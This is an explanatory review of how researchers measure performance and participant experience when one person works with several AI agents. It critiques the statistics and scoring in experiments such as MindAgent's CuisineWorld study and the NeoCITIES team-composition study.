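# People working with several AI teammates: measuring team performance and how the collaboration feels

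## What is measured when a person works with several AI agents

A human-AI team consists of at least one person and at least one AI agent who depend on each other's actions to reach a shared goal. The agents can be video game characters, drones, robots, or programs built on a language model. Researchers usually measure what the team achieved (orders filled, games won, actions taken) and how the person experienced the work (ratings of trust, engagement or usefulness). Most of their experiments pair one person with one agent. Both measures are harder to interpret when a person works with several agents.

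The dependence must be mutual. The US National Academies' chapter on military teams, *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models*, gives the example of an infantry soldier who relies heavily on a gun, a helmet and a map. This equipment improves the soldier's performance but has no interdependent part in the task, so it does not form a team with the soldier. *Assessing Performance in Human-AI Teams* (Schelble, 2025) adds that the agent must have its own role and significant agency. An AI teammate is therefore an agent that chooses and carries out its own actions within the team, while a program that only recommends an answer is an adviser.

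Many researchers use the term more loosely. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) reviewed 54 experiments on human-AI teaming, and in 18 of them the person accepted or rejected a recommendation and made the final decision. The review also sorted the teams by type of interdependence. In pooled work, members contribute to a common result without interacting. In sequential work, one member must act before another can. Reciprocal work goes back and forth between two members at a time, and in intensive work all members act as one unit. The type matters for measurement because adding up what each member did comes close to the team's total in pooled work but not in intensive work.

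Some researchers reject the word "teammate". The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argues that it misleads users about what a machine can do, and prefers terms such as "supertools". The National Academies committee kept the word because it draws attention to coordination, but denied that it implies equal authority. *Tool or Team-Mate?*, a news item about a paper from the German research centre RC Trust, separates three questions: what a system does, how people experience it, and what responsibility it should hold. Behavioural records provide evidence of what the system does, and questionnaires of how people experience it, but neither settles who should be responsible.

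### Three arrangements

In one arrangement, a person works with several AI teammates on the same task. Hughes and Habli list experiments with Netrek, a game in which one person and five to seven agents fought enemies together. In another arrangement, several people share one AI. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) included a condition with two people and one agent. Participants could not talk, and the game advanced only once everyone had acted, so that the agent could not win by speed. Participants then rated the team's fluency, trust, work balance and satisfaction. Their ratings may partly concern the other person.

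The remaining arrangement is supervision, where one person directs many agents. The supervisor sets goals, watches for trouble and intervenes, but may do none of the task work. A log with no task actions by the person can therefore be a sign of good supervision or, in another arrangement, of a team member with nothing left to do.

Hughes and Habli counted 34 experiments with one person and one AI, seven with two people and one AI, six with one person and two AIs, and none with several of both. According to *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (2026), earlier studies overwhelmingly used single-user chatbots, game bots, or a human secretly playing the AI, and these artificial settings limit what the studies can show about real work.

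### The records from one session

Suppose a person and three agents, A, B and C, fill orders in a simulated warehouse for ten minutes. Each order requires fetching an item, packing it and shipping it. Real experiments resemble this invented session. In one from Hughes and Habli's collection, a person and two agents gathered supermarket products to fill orders. The cooking game CuisineWorld has been used to vary the number of AI teammates working with one player.

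The session leaves three records. The completion count is 16 orders out of 20. The action log, a time-stamped list of everything each member did, contains 48 steps for those orders: 20 by A, 16 by B, 6 by C and 6 by the person. Afterwards the person rates five statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

- I enjoyed working with this team: 4
- I trusted the agents: 4
- The agents were useful: 5
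- My own work mattered to the result: 2
- I would work with this team again: 3

The count and the log are objective measures, which a researcher takes from the task or from recorded behaviour without asking anyone's opinion. The five answers are subjective measures, which are the participant's report of the experience.

Objective measures still involve judgement. Schelble gives the example of a reconnaissance task in which teams start with 1,000 points and lose some for each kind of failure, with a weight of 393.22 for alarms and 112.02 for warnings. Somebody chose those weights, and the same teams could rank differently with others. Li and Nakahara (2026) found this in *Measuring the Collaboration, Not the Agent*, where they simulated an analyst and an AI agent designing charts. Raising the weight of two components of their quality score from 0.40 to 0.60 was enough to put the pair ahead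 of the analyst working alone.

### What several agents change

In a pair, whatever the person did not do, the agent did. With three agents the subtraction no longer works, and a shared score gives no help. Moghaddasi (2026), in *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*, describes the difficulty, which computer scientists call the credit assignment problem: the same team reward follows a useful action, a redundant one and one with no effect. A classic remedy is the difference reward, which is the team's result minus the result it would have had without the member's action. Applied to whole members of the invented session, it might look like this:

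| Member | Steps in the log | Orders filled without this member | Difference from 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 20 | 11 | 5 |
| Agent B | 16 | 12 | 4 |
| Agent C | 6 | 15 | 1 |
| Person | 6 | 16 | 0 |

Agent C and the person took the same number of steps, but the team needed only one of the two. The differences add up to 10, not 16 orders, because the others partly take over when somebody is missing. When work overlaps, an agent can lose all credit for it. In Moghaddasi's simulation, an agent earns nothing for treating the same patch of ground in the same way as a teammate, even though the fire might have spread if neither had treated it.

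Estimating credit without such reruns is risky. Moghaddasi tested four trained "critics", networks that predict how well the team will do. They predicted the team's result well (an R² of about 0.9, where 1 is perfect), but their estimates of the credit for single actions were 9 to 42 times larger than the credit measured by replay. That simulation had no people in it. Replay is less reliable when the team includes a person, because an experimenter can restore the simulator to an earlier moment, but the person remembers the first run and may play differently.

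Blame has a similar problem, and people also do not divide it evenly. In the four studies in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), a total of 1,801 participants judged a morally serious mistake for which two partners were jointly responsible. They assigned more responsibility to the human when the partner was an AI than when it was another human. Because the studies covered only pairs, they do not show whether adding agents would reduce the person's share or leave it unchanged.

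People who work with more agents also have more to keep track of. In *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration*, Kotalwar, Das and Rosé (2026) ran 1,482 sessions with simulated people and found that adding collaborators could lower performance when nothing structured their coordination. Results improved when the collaborators had a shared memory and a designated participant had to approve certain actions. Because the people were simulated, the finding concerns coordination and provides little evidence about human attention.

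The zero in the person's row points to another risk, which is that a team can score well because the agents do not need the person. Schelble warns that the AI's actions should not dominate measures of team performance. The risk exists even when a person works with only one agent. *Who is Helping Whom?* (2025) paired people with advanced agents in the cooking game Overcooked and found consistently low interdependence, even though such agents earn high task rewards. With three capable agents, the person would presumably be even less necessary.

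A stricter test is whether the team performs better than either the person or the AI working alone. Li and Nakahara write this as L(team) < min(L(human), L(AI)), where L is loss (lower is better). Their simulated pair passed in 34.7% of the settings they tried, and only when the analyst had low expertise. For a team with several agents, the natural AI baseline is all the agents working together without the person.

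Finally, a single rating may have to cover all the agents. A person who trusts agents A and B at 5 and C at 2 might answer 4 to "I trusted the agents", which is a fair average but hides that C needs attention. The person may also not judge the agents separately. Researchers call it system-wide trust when one component's failure lowers trust in the rest, and component-level trust when people judge each component by its own record. In *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?*, Rice, Winter and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 94 people to imagine a flight on which the oxygen masks dropped by mistake or a flight without that failure. People who imagined the failure trusted the masks less, and also the autopilot, the flaps and the landing gear. The study used automated devices in a written scenario, so applying its findings to AI teammates is an assumption.

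### One program, several copies, or different systems

"Three agents" can mean one program that controls three bodies, three copies of one model that run separately and each act on what they see, or three different systems, perhaps from different companies. Moghaddasi's simulation is an example of the second kind, with eight firefighting agents that use the same network.

Participants often cannot tell whether they are working with one agent or several, so they go by how the system is presented. *Meet My Sidekick!* (Moore, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used one robot with two voices, named Ping and Pong. In one condition, Ping appeared to control the head and Pong the arm. In another, the two appeared to share the whole body and said "we". When the robot fumbled a sorting task, 8 of 12 participants in the divided condition blamed Pong, while 8 of 12 in the shared condition blamed both. The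 robot and its failure were the same in both conditions. Earlier work that Moore and colleagues describe found the reverse effect, with three robots that spoke in unison with one voice coming across as a single identity.

What a rating of each teammate means depends on whether the agents are one program, copies of one model, or different systems. If one program controls all three bodies, the three ratings describe the same decision-maker, and differences between them reflect position, voice or luck. If the agents are copies of one model, a fault in one is probably present in the others, so it can be reasonable to lose trust in all three after one fails. That may be a mistake if they are different systems. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models in small teams of AI agents, without human participants, and found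 that models of nearly equal general capability differed by up to 11 points out of 100 as teammates. An average rating for such a mixed team would not describe any of its members. Studies therefore need to report both what the agents were and what participants believed they were.

### What makes a team good

Research on human teams offers a broader standard than the score. The psychologist J. Richard Hackman noted that experimenters choose tasks with results that are easy to count, such as right answers or minutes taken, whereas most work in organisations can't be measured so cleanly. His *A Normative Model of Work Team Effectiveness* (1983) proposes three criteria. First, the output should satisfy the people who receive or review it. Second, the way members work should leave them at least as able to work together on later tasks. Third, the experience should satisfy members' personal needs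 more than it frustrates them. A group that delivers an acceptable product but "burns itself up" in the process fails the second criterion.

Hackman judges a team by how good its output is, whether its members could go on working together, and what the work does for them. He wrote about people in organisations, so these criteria need some adjustment for teams that include AI agents. Here, the third criterion covers only what the work does for the person. Whether the team could go on working together depends partly on whether the agents retain what the person has taught them.

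| Part of team quality | Completion count | Action log | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Quantity, and quality only if someone checks the orders | Errors, delays, who did what | The person's opinion of the result |
| Ability to continue together | Only over repeated sessions | Corrections the person makes from one session to the next | Willingness to work with the team again |
| The person's own benefit | Nothing direct | Idle time and share of the work, as hints | Enjoyment, workload, sense of having mattered |

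Even for output, the count does not fully meet Hackman's criterion, because he relied on clients' and managers' judgement, and a simulated warehouse has no customers to reject a badly packed order. The team's ability to keep working together is the hardest criterion to observe in a single session. Li and Nakahara show how a log could be used to measure it. Over five sessions, the number of corrections their simulated analyst needed to reach a fixed standard fell from 2.18 to 0.70 when the agent kept earlier feedback, and rose from 1.95 to 2.47 when it did not. They leave the sense of agency, trust and workload to questionnaires.

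### Designs, ratings and significance

Researchers can compare conditions, such as working with one AI teammate or three, using a within-subject or between-subject design. In a within-subject design, every participant goes through both conditions, so each person serves as their own comparison. Practice or fatigue can be mistaken for an effect of the condition, so researchers vary the order across participants. In a between-subject design, each participant goes through only one condition. This avoids order effects, but the groups may differ by chance, so the study needs more people. Moore and colleagues combined the two designs by having each participant meet one version of the robot and do all three tasks.

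A Likert item is one statement with a fixed range of answers, like each of the five above. A Likert scale combines several items meant to measure the same thing, and researchers need separate evidence that they do. The five warehouse answers average 3.6, but the items don't form a scale because each asks about a different matter. The steps within an item may also be unequal, so moving from 2 to 3 may not mean as much as moving from 4 to 5.

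The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the conditions did not really differ. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05, though the difference may still be small or unimportant. In *NestRL* (2026), a within-subject study of people playing with one AI partner at a time, players' improvement over successive rounds differed significantly between two agents (p = .008).

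A large p-value does not show that there is no difference. *From Dyads to Groups* (2026) gave people emotional support from two, three or four AI agents and found that the number of agents had no significant effect on how effective the support seemed (p = 0.15). The paper interprets this as a sign of diminishing returns and suggests that interchangeable agents add mental load. The result does not establish either claim, because the test could have missed a modest benefit or a modest harm. The same caution applies to Moore and colleagues' results. Blame differed significantly between the two-voice conditions in the sorting task (p = 0.04) but not in a second task (p = 0.29), even though the number of participants in the divided condition who blamed Pong fell only from 8 to 7 out of 12.

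When one participant rates three agents, all three ratings reflect that person's mood and way of using the scale. An analysis that treats them as independent observations will produce too many false positives.

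## Experiments that change the number of AI teammates

The most direct way to learn what an extra AI teammate contributes is to keep the task the same and change how many agents work with the person. *MindAgent* (Gong, Huang and colleagues, 2023) did this with a cooking game. Twelve people played it alone, with one, two or three agents controlled by a language model, and with agents that acted at random. The study is out of date as a test of AI because it used a June 2023 version of GPT-4, but it is still a good example of how a team's score and a player's experience can diverge, and of how little a small experiment can settle.

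### A kitchen with one dispatcher

The game, CuisineWorld, is a simplified text version of the commercial game Overcooked!. Orders for dishes keep arriving, and an order fails if nobody serves the dish in time. The kitchen has a storage area, a serving table and eight kinds of cooking tools, and the full game has 27 ingredients, 33 dishes and 12 levels. On each turn a team member can go to a location, pick something up, put it down, switch on a tool or do nothing. While a tool is running, nobody else can use it, so team members can get in each other's way.

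Participants played level 3, where customers order salmon sushi and tuna sushi. A game lasted up to 60 steps, and time moved forward only when the player clicked a button. Gong and colleagues chose this turn-based interface so that the ratings would not depend on the player's skill with a keyboard or on GPT-4's response time. It also prevented the agents from taking over the work by acting faster than the player.

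A single model made the decisions for all the agents. At every step it received the recipes, the rules, some hints, a worked example, the current state of the kitchen and a record of recent moves, and it returned one command per agent. This was mostly to reduce cost, since separate models would each have needed a copy of the recipes and rules, reports on what the others were doing, and their own call to GPT-4 at each step.

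The experiment therefore varied the number of agents that one program controlled. Going from one agent to three added agents to carry out tasks, but the same program still made all their decisions. Three models that decided separately could have duplicated work or misread each other's plans, and a person working with them might have had more to keep track of.

### The collaboration score

Gong and colleagues measure a team's performance at five order frequencies. For each frequency they divide the number of completed orders by the number of completed and failed orders together. The collaboration score is the average of the five rates:

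collaboration score = (1/M) × Σ [completed / (completed + failed)], with M = 5

The idea is that almost any team can keep up when orders are rare, but a well-coordinated team can keep up with faster orders than a poorly coordinated one. The gap between orders is three times as long at the slowest pace as at the fastest.

Before the user study, the dispatcher ran teams that consisted only of agents. These are the results for level 3:

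| Pace of orders | 2 agents | 3 agents | 4 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest | 10/26 | 12/25 | 16/27 |
| Second | 10/17 | 14/20 | 16/19 |
| Third | 11/13 | 13/14 | 15/17 |
| Fourth | 12/12 | 10/10 | 12/13 |
| Slowest | 11/11 | 12/12 | 12/12 |
| Collaboration score | 0.764 | 0.822 | 0.848 |

For three agents, the five rates are 0.48, 0.70, 0.929, 1 and 1, which average 0.822. Because the score averages rates, a slow period with 10 orders counts as much as a busy one with 25. Pooling all the orders instead would give 61 out of 81, or 0.753.

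How much extra agents help also depends on the pace. At the fastest pace, the completion rate rises from 38% with two agents to 59% with four, but at the slowest, two agents already complete everything. The score averages over these conditions, so it improves by only 0.084.

Even that improvement is uncertain. When comparing GPT-4 with other models, Gong and colleagues give a score of 0.686 for two GPT-4 agents on the same level, instead of 0.764. This discrepancy is larger than the difference in score between two agents and three. They do not explain it, and it could come from a second set of runs or a copying error.

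Level 3 was also unusually favourable to larger teams. Across all 12 levels, the average score was 0.673 with two agents, 0.694 with three and 0.692 with four. The score rose with each added agent only on level 3 and one other level, so level 3 was one of the levels where extra teammates were most likely to help a human player.

### What happened when people joined

The 12 participants, ten men and two women, each played in all five conditions, in random order. The software counted completed and failed orders and stored every action by the player and the agents so the researchers could replay the games. After each game, the player filled in a survey with 5-point ratings.

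Gong and colleagues hypothesized that people would achieve more with AI agents than alone, achieve more with several agents than with one, and find the shared game more productive and more fun. The success rate differed between the conditions overall (F(4,55) = 28.11, p < 0.001). Teams with model-driven agents did better than people playing alone, regardless of the number of agents (p < 0.001), which supports the first hypothesis. The results did not support the second hypothesis, since the success rate with one agent did not differ significantly from that with two (p = 0.774) or three (p = 0.231).

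The ratings supported the third hypothesis. Players had more fun with the model-driven agents than alone (p = 0.0126) and felt that working with them raised productivity (p = 0.0104). They found these agents more predictable than the random ones (p < 0.001). The random agents served as a control, showing that people were responding to their teammates' competence and not merely to having company.

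Adding agents had less effect on players' ratings. Players depended more on the agents when there were more of them, but they did not rate the agents significantly differently on trust, helpfulness or predictability. That would make sense for trust and predictability, since the same dispatcher made the decisions whether it controlled one agent or three.

The players' comments were less positive. Gong and colleagues report that players often "felt sidelined and less involved" as the number of agents grew, and that this made the game less enjoyable. They recommend that game developers adjust the AI's performance to keep players engaged. The loss of involvement and enjoyment is the study's best-known finding, but the evidence for it is thin. Gong and colleagues do not say how many players made such comments, and they give no statistical test of a decline in enjoyment between one agent and three.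 In a chart caption, they write only that people enjoy the game more with "the right number of agents".

Still, players may have a plausible reason to feel this way. In the agent-only runs at the fastest pace, teams of two, three and four dealt with 26, 25 and 27 orders, so the amount of work stayed about the same while the number of workers doubled. A person's share of the team's turns falls from half with one agent to a quarter with three. At a slow pace, the agents may be able to fill every order themselves, and a player could then feel unnecessary even if the agents never took over a task the player had started.

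### Sixty scores from twelve people

A problem with the statistical analysis affects all of these p-values. In an analysis of variance (ANOVA), the F statistic is the ratio of the variation between the conditions' averages to the variation of scores within conditions. A large F indicates that at least one average differs from another. The conditions here included playing alone and playing with random agents, so an F of 28.11 is not enough to establish whether three agents are better than one.

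The numbers in brackets after F are degrees of freedom. The first is the number of conditions minus one, or 4. The second depends on how much independent information there is for estimating the random variation. If 60 different people had each played once, it would be 60 − 5 = 55. With 12 people who each played in all five conditions, the appropriate test first removes differences in general skill between people, which leaves (5 − 1) × (12 − 1) = 44. Gong and colleagues report 55, so they apparently treated the 60 scores as if they came from 60 different people.

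Differences in skill between players remain in the analysis as noise. This matters more than the difference between 44 and 55, because the value of F needed for significance is about 2.6 in either case. An invented example with four players shows the effect of this noise. The numbers are percentages of orders completed.

| Player | With one agent | With three agents | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 56 | 6 |
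| 2 | 60 | 65 | 5 |
| 3 | 70 | 77 | 7 |
| 4 | 80 | 86 | 6 |

Every player does better with three agents, by nearly the same amount. A test that compares each player with themselves gives a p-value below 0.001. A test that treats the columns as scores from eight different people gives a p-value of about 0.54, because the average gain of 6 points is small compared with the 30-point gap between the weakest and strongest players.

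If players who did well in one CuisineWorld condition tended to do well in the others, the reported p-values are probably too large. The evidence for an advantage over playing alone would then be even stronger than it looks. The comparison of one agent with three is harder to judge, because a correct analysis might have produced a p-value well below 0.231 but might also have left the conclusion unchanged.

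The error can also go in the other direction. Gong and colleagues compared pairs of conditions with Tukey's test, which uses one estimate of random variation for all the comparisons. If scores varied little when people played with random agents and a lot when they played with three model-driven agents, that estimate would be too small for comparisons involving the three model-driven agents, and the p-values for those comparisons would be too low. A repeated-measures analysis also needs a correction when the variation is uneven.

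Tukey's test accounts for the greater chance of a fluke when comparing all ten pairs of the five conditions, but not for the number of survey questions. Gong and colleagues chart seven ratings. A strict correction divides 0.05 by seven, which requires a p-value below about 0.007, and neither the fun result nor the productivity result meets that threshold. But these p-values may be too large for the reason above, so the evidence that people enjoyed the shared game more is moderate.

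### What twelve people can show

A small sample can be enough to detect a large effect. A study that compares each of 12 people with themselves has an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of about 0.9 standard deviations, where the standard deviation measures how much the difference varies from person to person. If the gain from two extra agents has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the study would usually detect an average gain of 13 points. It would detect a gain of 7.5 points only about one time in three, and would need about 34 participants to detect it 80% of the time. These figures assume a single planned comparison, and the chances are lower with ten.

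In the agent-only runs, going from two team members to four raised the collaboration score by about 8 points on level 3, which gives a rough idea of what gain to expect. If human players gained as much from having three agents instead of one, this experiment would probably have missed it.

A confidence interval would show which effects are compatible with the non-significant result. Suppose the average gain from one agent to three was 6 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 16. The p-value would be about 0.2, close to the one in the study. Such a result is compatible with no gain and with a gain large enough to matter to a game designer. To show that extra agents make no practical difference, researchers would have to decide beforehand which differences are too small to matter, perhaps those within 5 points either way, and then show that all the plausible values fall in that range.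 That usually takes many more than 12 people.

The same reasoning applies to trust. The claim in one caption that there is "no difference in terms of trust" as agents are added is stronger than the data support. With 12 participants, one person who changes a rating by one point moves the average by 0.08. A real decline of a quarter of a point on the 5-point scale might therefore be hard to distinguish from ordinary changes in mood.

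A small sample also makes order effects harder to cancel. Everyone played the same level in every condition, so they presumably got better at making sushi with practice. Five conditions can be ordered in 120 ways, so with only 12 people, random ordering can easily place one condition later on average than another.

### What changed in the published version

The first version of *MindAgent* appeared in September 2023, and Gong, Huang and colleagues (2024) published a revised version at a computational linguistics conference in June 2024. The participants, the test statistics (including the 55 degrees of freedom) and the account of players feeling sidelined are the same, but the conclusions are more cautious in two places.

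The first version reported the non-significant comparisons between numbers of agents but did not state a conclusion about the second hypothesis. The published version says that the researchers were "unable to confirm" it. The first version also concluded from the agent-only runs that more agents lead to greater efficiency. The published version says that performance generally rises from two agents to three but may drop with more than three, because coordination becomes more complex.

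When they describe the players' comments, Gong and colleagues write that larger numbers of agents improved success rates while reducing enjoyment. The average success rate may have been higher with more agents in their sample, but the difference was not significant, so their own test does not establish that adding agents improved it. The evidence for reduced enjoyment comes from players' comments, so the trade-off between performance and enjoyment remains a hypothesis.

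Most of the published limitations concern the model, such as GPT-4's dependence on feedback from the game and its sensitivity to the wording of its instructions. Another is that the researchers did not film players or observe their screens, which makes their intentions harder to infer. The list does not include the sample size.

### Later studies with more than one agent

Some studies from 2025 and 2026 come close to this design, but none of those discussed here repeats it. Repeating it would require one person to work with a varying number of language-model teammates on a shared task, with a team score and ratings.

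*From Dyads to Groups*, the study of emotional support from AI agents, comes closest in how it varies the number of agents. It found no significant difference between two, three and four agents, but it also included an experiment that compared one agent with two. Participants described a distressing personal problem, talked about it for at least five rounds, and then rated how much the conversation had helped on a scale from 1 to 7. The average rating was 5.39 with two agents and 4.83 with one (p = 0.006). Participants also felt more connected to the pair, but did not find it significantly more trustworthy (p = 0.251). As in CuisineWorld, one program ran all the agents, and a single call to GPT-4o generated the messages from both.

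In both CuisineWorld and the support chats, the benefit of adding agents came early and then levelled off. The clear improvement in CuisineWorld came from having any agent, while in the support chats it came from the second agent. The chats also had no shared task and no score, so they can't show whether performance and experience change in different ways as agents are added.

Here, too, the analysis treated repeated measurements as independent. Most participants took part in two sessions, one about anger and one about fear, and the comparison of one agent with two used 262 sessions from 140 people. This probably made the p-value too small, because each person met only one version of the system, and a second session with the same person adds less information than a session with somebody new. In CuisineWorld, each person went through all the conditions, and ignoring this tends to hide real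 differences. A rough correction for the support chats suggests that if people gave the same rating in both sessions, the p-value could rise from 0.006 to about 0.05, which would make the advantage of two agents borderline. The increase would be smaller if their ratings differed.

Differences between samples are another reason for caution. *From Dyads to Groups* tested two agents without special roles in all three of its experiments. Their average rating was 5.39 in the first experiment, 4.91 in the second and 4.82 in the third. The last figure is almost the same as the 4.83 that a single agent received in the first experiment. People were not randomly assigned between experiments, so this does not invalidate the finding, but it shows how much average ratings can vary when the number of agents stays the same. The drop from 5.39 to 4.91 is larger than the gap between three agents (5.33) and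 four (4.92) in the second experiment.

In *LLM-based In-situ Thought Exchanges for Critical Paper Reading* (2025), 46 students spent two weeks training to read research papers critically, with one AI agent, three agents, or none. Four doctoral students scored their written answers to critical-thinking questions from before and after the training, without knowing which were which. The students also rated their own critical thinking and workload, and the software logged how they used the system. These measures are stronger than a completion count and a short survey because they can show whether people who believe they have improved write better answers.

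The groups differed in more than the number of agents. The single agent represented one fixed academic field outside the student's own. With three agents, the model chose three fields to suit each section of the paper, and students could also approve, reject or pin individual agents. A difference between the groups could therefore come from the variety of viewpoints, the better match with the text or the extra controls. The agents gave feedback only on request and did none of the reading or writing, so they were closer to advisers than to teammates. With about 15 students in each group, the study could reliably detect only differences of about one standard deviation or more.

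*Beyond Partner Diversity* also varied the size of the team, but by adding a second person and not a second agent.

*How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026) reports a small sample more carefully. Its 13 participants each completed eight tasks in which they revised plans for a group of AI agents. Because the sample was small, the researchers compared each participant's results across conditions and reported the differences without relying on significance tests. This avoids treating 13 people as a larger sample, but it does not make small differences meaningful. The two highest average ratings for ease of use were 6.000 and 5.846, a total difference of two points across 13 people, which two participants could have produced by each giving a rating one point higher.

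The studies with people also leave open whether players feel unnecessary because there are many agents or because there is too little work. Researchers could test this in CuisineWorld, where they can change how often orders arrive. They could compare a person with one agent, a person with three agents at the same pace, and a person with three agents and twice as many orders. If players still felt unnecessary with twice as many orders, the number of agents would be the more likely cause. If the feeling went away, designers could keep all three agents and give the team more to do.

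## Experiments that mix people and AI in different proportions

Composition experiments replace people with AI agents while keeping the team the same size. This makes scores easier to compare than in experiments that add agents to a fixed number of people, where the team gets larger. But if members then feel less like a team, the cause could be the agents' presence or the absence of the people they replaced.

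*Who/What is My Teammate?* (McNeese, Schelble and colleagues, 2021) compared all four possible combinations in a three-member team: three people; two people and one AI; one person and two AIs; and three AIs. Mixed teams scored about twice as high as all-human teams, but their members gave much lower ratings of how well the team shared knowledge and understanding.

### Emergencies in a simulated city

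The teams played NeoCITIES, a simulation long used in research on human teams, in which team members respond to emergencies in a fictional city. One member runs the fire service, one the police and one the hazardous materials unit, and each controls three resources, such as a squad car or a chemical truck. Every emergency has a time limit, and many need resources from several members, often in a particular order. A tanker collision, for example, requires a squad car, a fire truck and a chemical truck.

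The researchers recruited 60 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Each condition had ten teams of three, with 30 people across the all-human teams, 20 across the teams with one AI, and 10 across the teams with two AIs. Each team played five rounds of about five minutes, and the participants then filled in a survey. They knew from the start whether they would have AI teammates and which roles the agents would take.

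One model controlled all the agents. It had learned the game through reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by numerical rewards. It practised all three roles over 200,000 iterations in a copy of the simulation, and earned a reward when it moved a resource closer to an emergency that needed it. The human players had a page of instructions and some short videos.

People could use a chat window, but the agents could not. A person with two AI teammates therefore had nobody to talk to.

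The ten AI-only teams were ten runs of the same model, so their results show how much that model's performance varies from run to run, but not how well other AI teams would do.

### Scoring speed and timing

For each emergency, the simulation works out how much of the available time the team used and multiplies this by a difficulty level from 1 to 3:

event score = (end − start) / (limit − start) × difficulty

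An emergency that the team resolves immediately scores 0, and one that it misses scores its full difficulty. The sum of these event scores is the raw score, so a low raw score is good. A second formula converts it to a scale on which high is good:

team score = 100 × (worst − raw) / (worst − best + 1)

"Worst" is the raw score of a team that resolves no emergencies, and "best" is the raw score of a team that resolves every emergency immediately. Suppose a round has three emergencies, with difficulties 1, 2 and 3. The worst raw score is 6 and the best is 0. A team that takes half the available time for the first emergency and a quarter of it for the second, and misses the third, has a raw score of 0.5 + 0.5 + 3 = 4. Its team score is 100 × 2/7, or about 29.

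A team that resolves all three but takes half the available time for each scores only 43. The measure therefore depends heavily on speed, which favors agents that learned to send resources quickly.

The simulation also calculates a score for situational awareness, which normally means understanding a situation well enough to anticipate what comes next. The score runs from 0 to 5 and has two parts. Sequencing, worth up to 3 points, is the share of sent resources that were correct, multiplied by the number of resources the emergency required. Synchronicity starts at 2 points and falls as the gap between the first and last arrivals grows.

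If a team sends four vehicles to the tanker collision and three of them are correct, it gets 3/4 × 3 = 2.25 for sequencing. If it loses half a point for the gap between arrivals, it gets 1.5 for synchronicity and 3.75 overall.

Both parts of the awareness score measure what the vehicles did, and awareness is inferred from that. McNeese and colleagues describe sequencing as a measure of whether resources arrived in the right order, but their calculation depends only on how many were correct. An agent can also contribute to a good synchronicity score by sending its vehicle as soon as an emergency appears, without taking account of its teammates. The awareness score depends on the same arrivals as the team score, so it is not independent evidence of good teamwork. McNeese and colleagues note that the two scores are closely related.

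### The first agent made the difference

The AI-only teams had the highest team scores and the all-human teams the lowest. The mixed teams scored 17% lower than the AI-only teams.

| Team | People surveyed | Team score | Perceived team cognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three people | 30 | Lowest | 74.82 |
| Two people, one AI | 20 | About twice the all-human score | 43.78 |
| One person, two AIs | 10 | About twice the all-human score | 43.00 |
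| Three AIs | 0 | Highest | No survey |

The two types of mixed team did not differ significantly in team score (p = .948), and their averages were within 0.32% of each other. All the other differences in team score were significant (p < .001). The all-human teams also scored lowest on situational awareness, but the other three types did not differ significantly from one another.

This non-significant result is more informative than most because teams in the same condition seem to have had similar scores. Judging by the residual error in one of the paper's regressions, those scores typically varied by about 3 points out of 100. If so, the data are hard to reconcile with a gap of much more than 3 points between the two types of mixed team. The result is stronger evidence of equality than the comparison of one and three agents in CuisineWorld.

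It is less clear why they were equal. The score doubled with the first agent, stayed level with the second and rose again with the third. If each agent had simply replaced a slower player, the score should have risen every time. McNeese and colleagues suggest people may have followed the AI's lead. Players could open a map that showed where resources were going, so they could have coordinated with an agent without talking to it.

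The assignment of roles could also explain the results. The first agent on a team always ran the hazardous materials unit and the second always ran the fire service, so in teams with two agents the person always ran the police. McNeese and colleagues argue that this could not have affected the results because the roles carried equal responsibility. But roles with equal responsibility can still differ in difficulty. If the hazardous materials unit was the bottleneck, an agent would have helped far more there than in another role. The experiment cannot test this because the agents never swapped roles.

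The experiment also compared human beginners with an expert AI. Scores did not change significantly over the five rounds (p = .489), so there is no sign that people caught up with practice. A group of experienced human players would have helped separate the effect of having an AI teammate from the effect of having a skilled teammate.

Three AI agents without a person did even better than both types of mixed team. By the standard of beating the AI alone, the people made the teams worse at this task.

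### Did feeling like a team predict the score?

Perceived team cognition is members' rating of how far their team shares knowledge, roles and understanding. The survey measured it with five-point items about shared knowledge, the team environment (including trust) and interaction between members, combined into a total out of 100. The average was 31.04 points lower in teams with one AI than in teams with none, and another 0.78 points lower in teams with two. McNeese and colleagues give no statistical test for these differences, and the average for teams with two AIs comes from only ten people.

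The paper's abstract describes the mixed teams as "58% below the all-human teams", which appears to be a mistake. Their average of 43 points was about 58% *of* the all-human average, or about 42% below it.

Perceived team cognition predicted performance in the paper's analysis, although the abstract says it did not. In a linear regression, which estimates how one quantity changes with others, the three parts of perceived team cognition together explained 94% of the variation in team scores. The relationship was negative, so teams that felt they understood each other better tended to score lower. The clearest result was for interaction between members (p = .02).

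The regression doesn't show that mutual understanding harms performance, because it pooled 30 teams from three conditions. All-human teams had higher ratings of mutual understanding but lower scores than mixed teams, so a line fitted through all the teams would probably slope downwards even if better understanding helped every kind of team.

An invented example with three teams per condition illustrates the problem:

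| Condition | Perceived team cognition | Team score |
|---|---|---|
| Three people | 70 | 20 |
| Three people | 75 | 25 |
| Three people | 80 | 30 |
| Two people, one AI | 39 | 45 |
| Two people, one AI | 44 | 50 |
| Two people, one AI | 49 | 55 |
| One person, two AIs | 38 | 45 |
| One person, two AIs | 43 | 50 |
| One person, two AIs | 48 | 55 |

Within each condition, a team that rates its shared understanding 5 points higher also scores 5 points higher. But the relationship reverses across all nine teams, an example of Simpson's paradox. The correlation between rating and score is −0.82, and a rating 10 points higher goes with a score nearly 7 points lower.

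McNeese and colleagues recognise part of this, writing that the negative relationship arises because perceived cognition was stronger in the underperforming human-only teams. Their regression therefore mostly repeats what the averages already showed.

Including the condition in the regression would solve this problem by comparing each team only with others of the same type. With only the ten teams in one condition, a correlation would have to be stronger than about 0.63 to be significant. Combining the within-condition comparisons from all three conditions lowers that threshold to about 0.37, so the existing data could reveal a moderately strong relationship.

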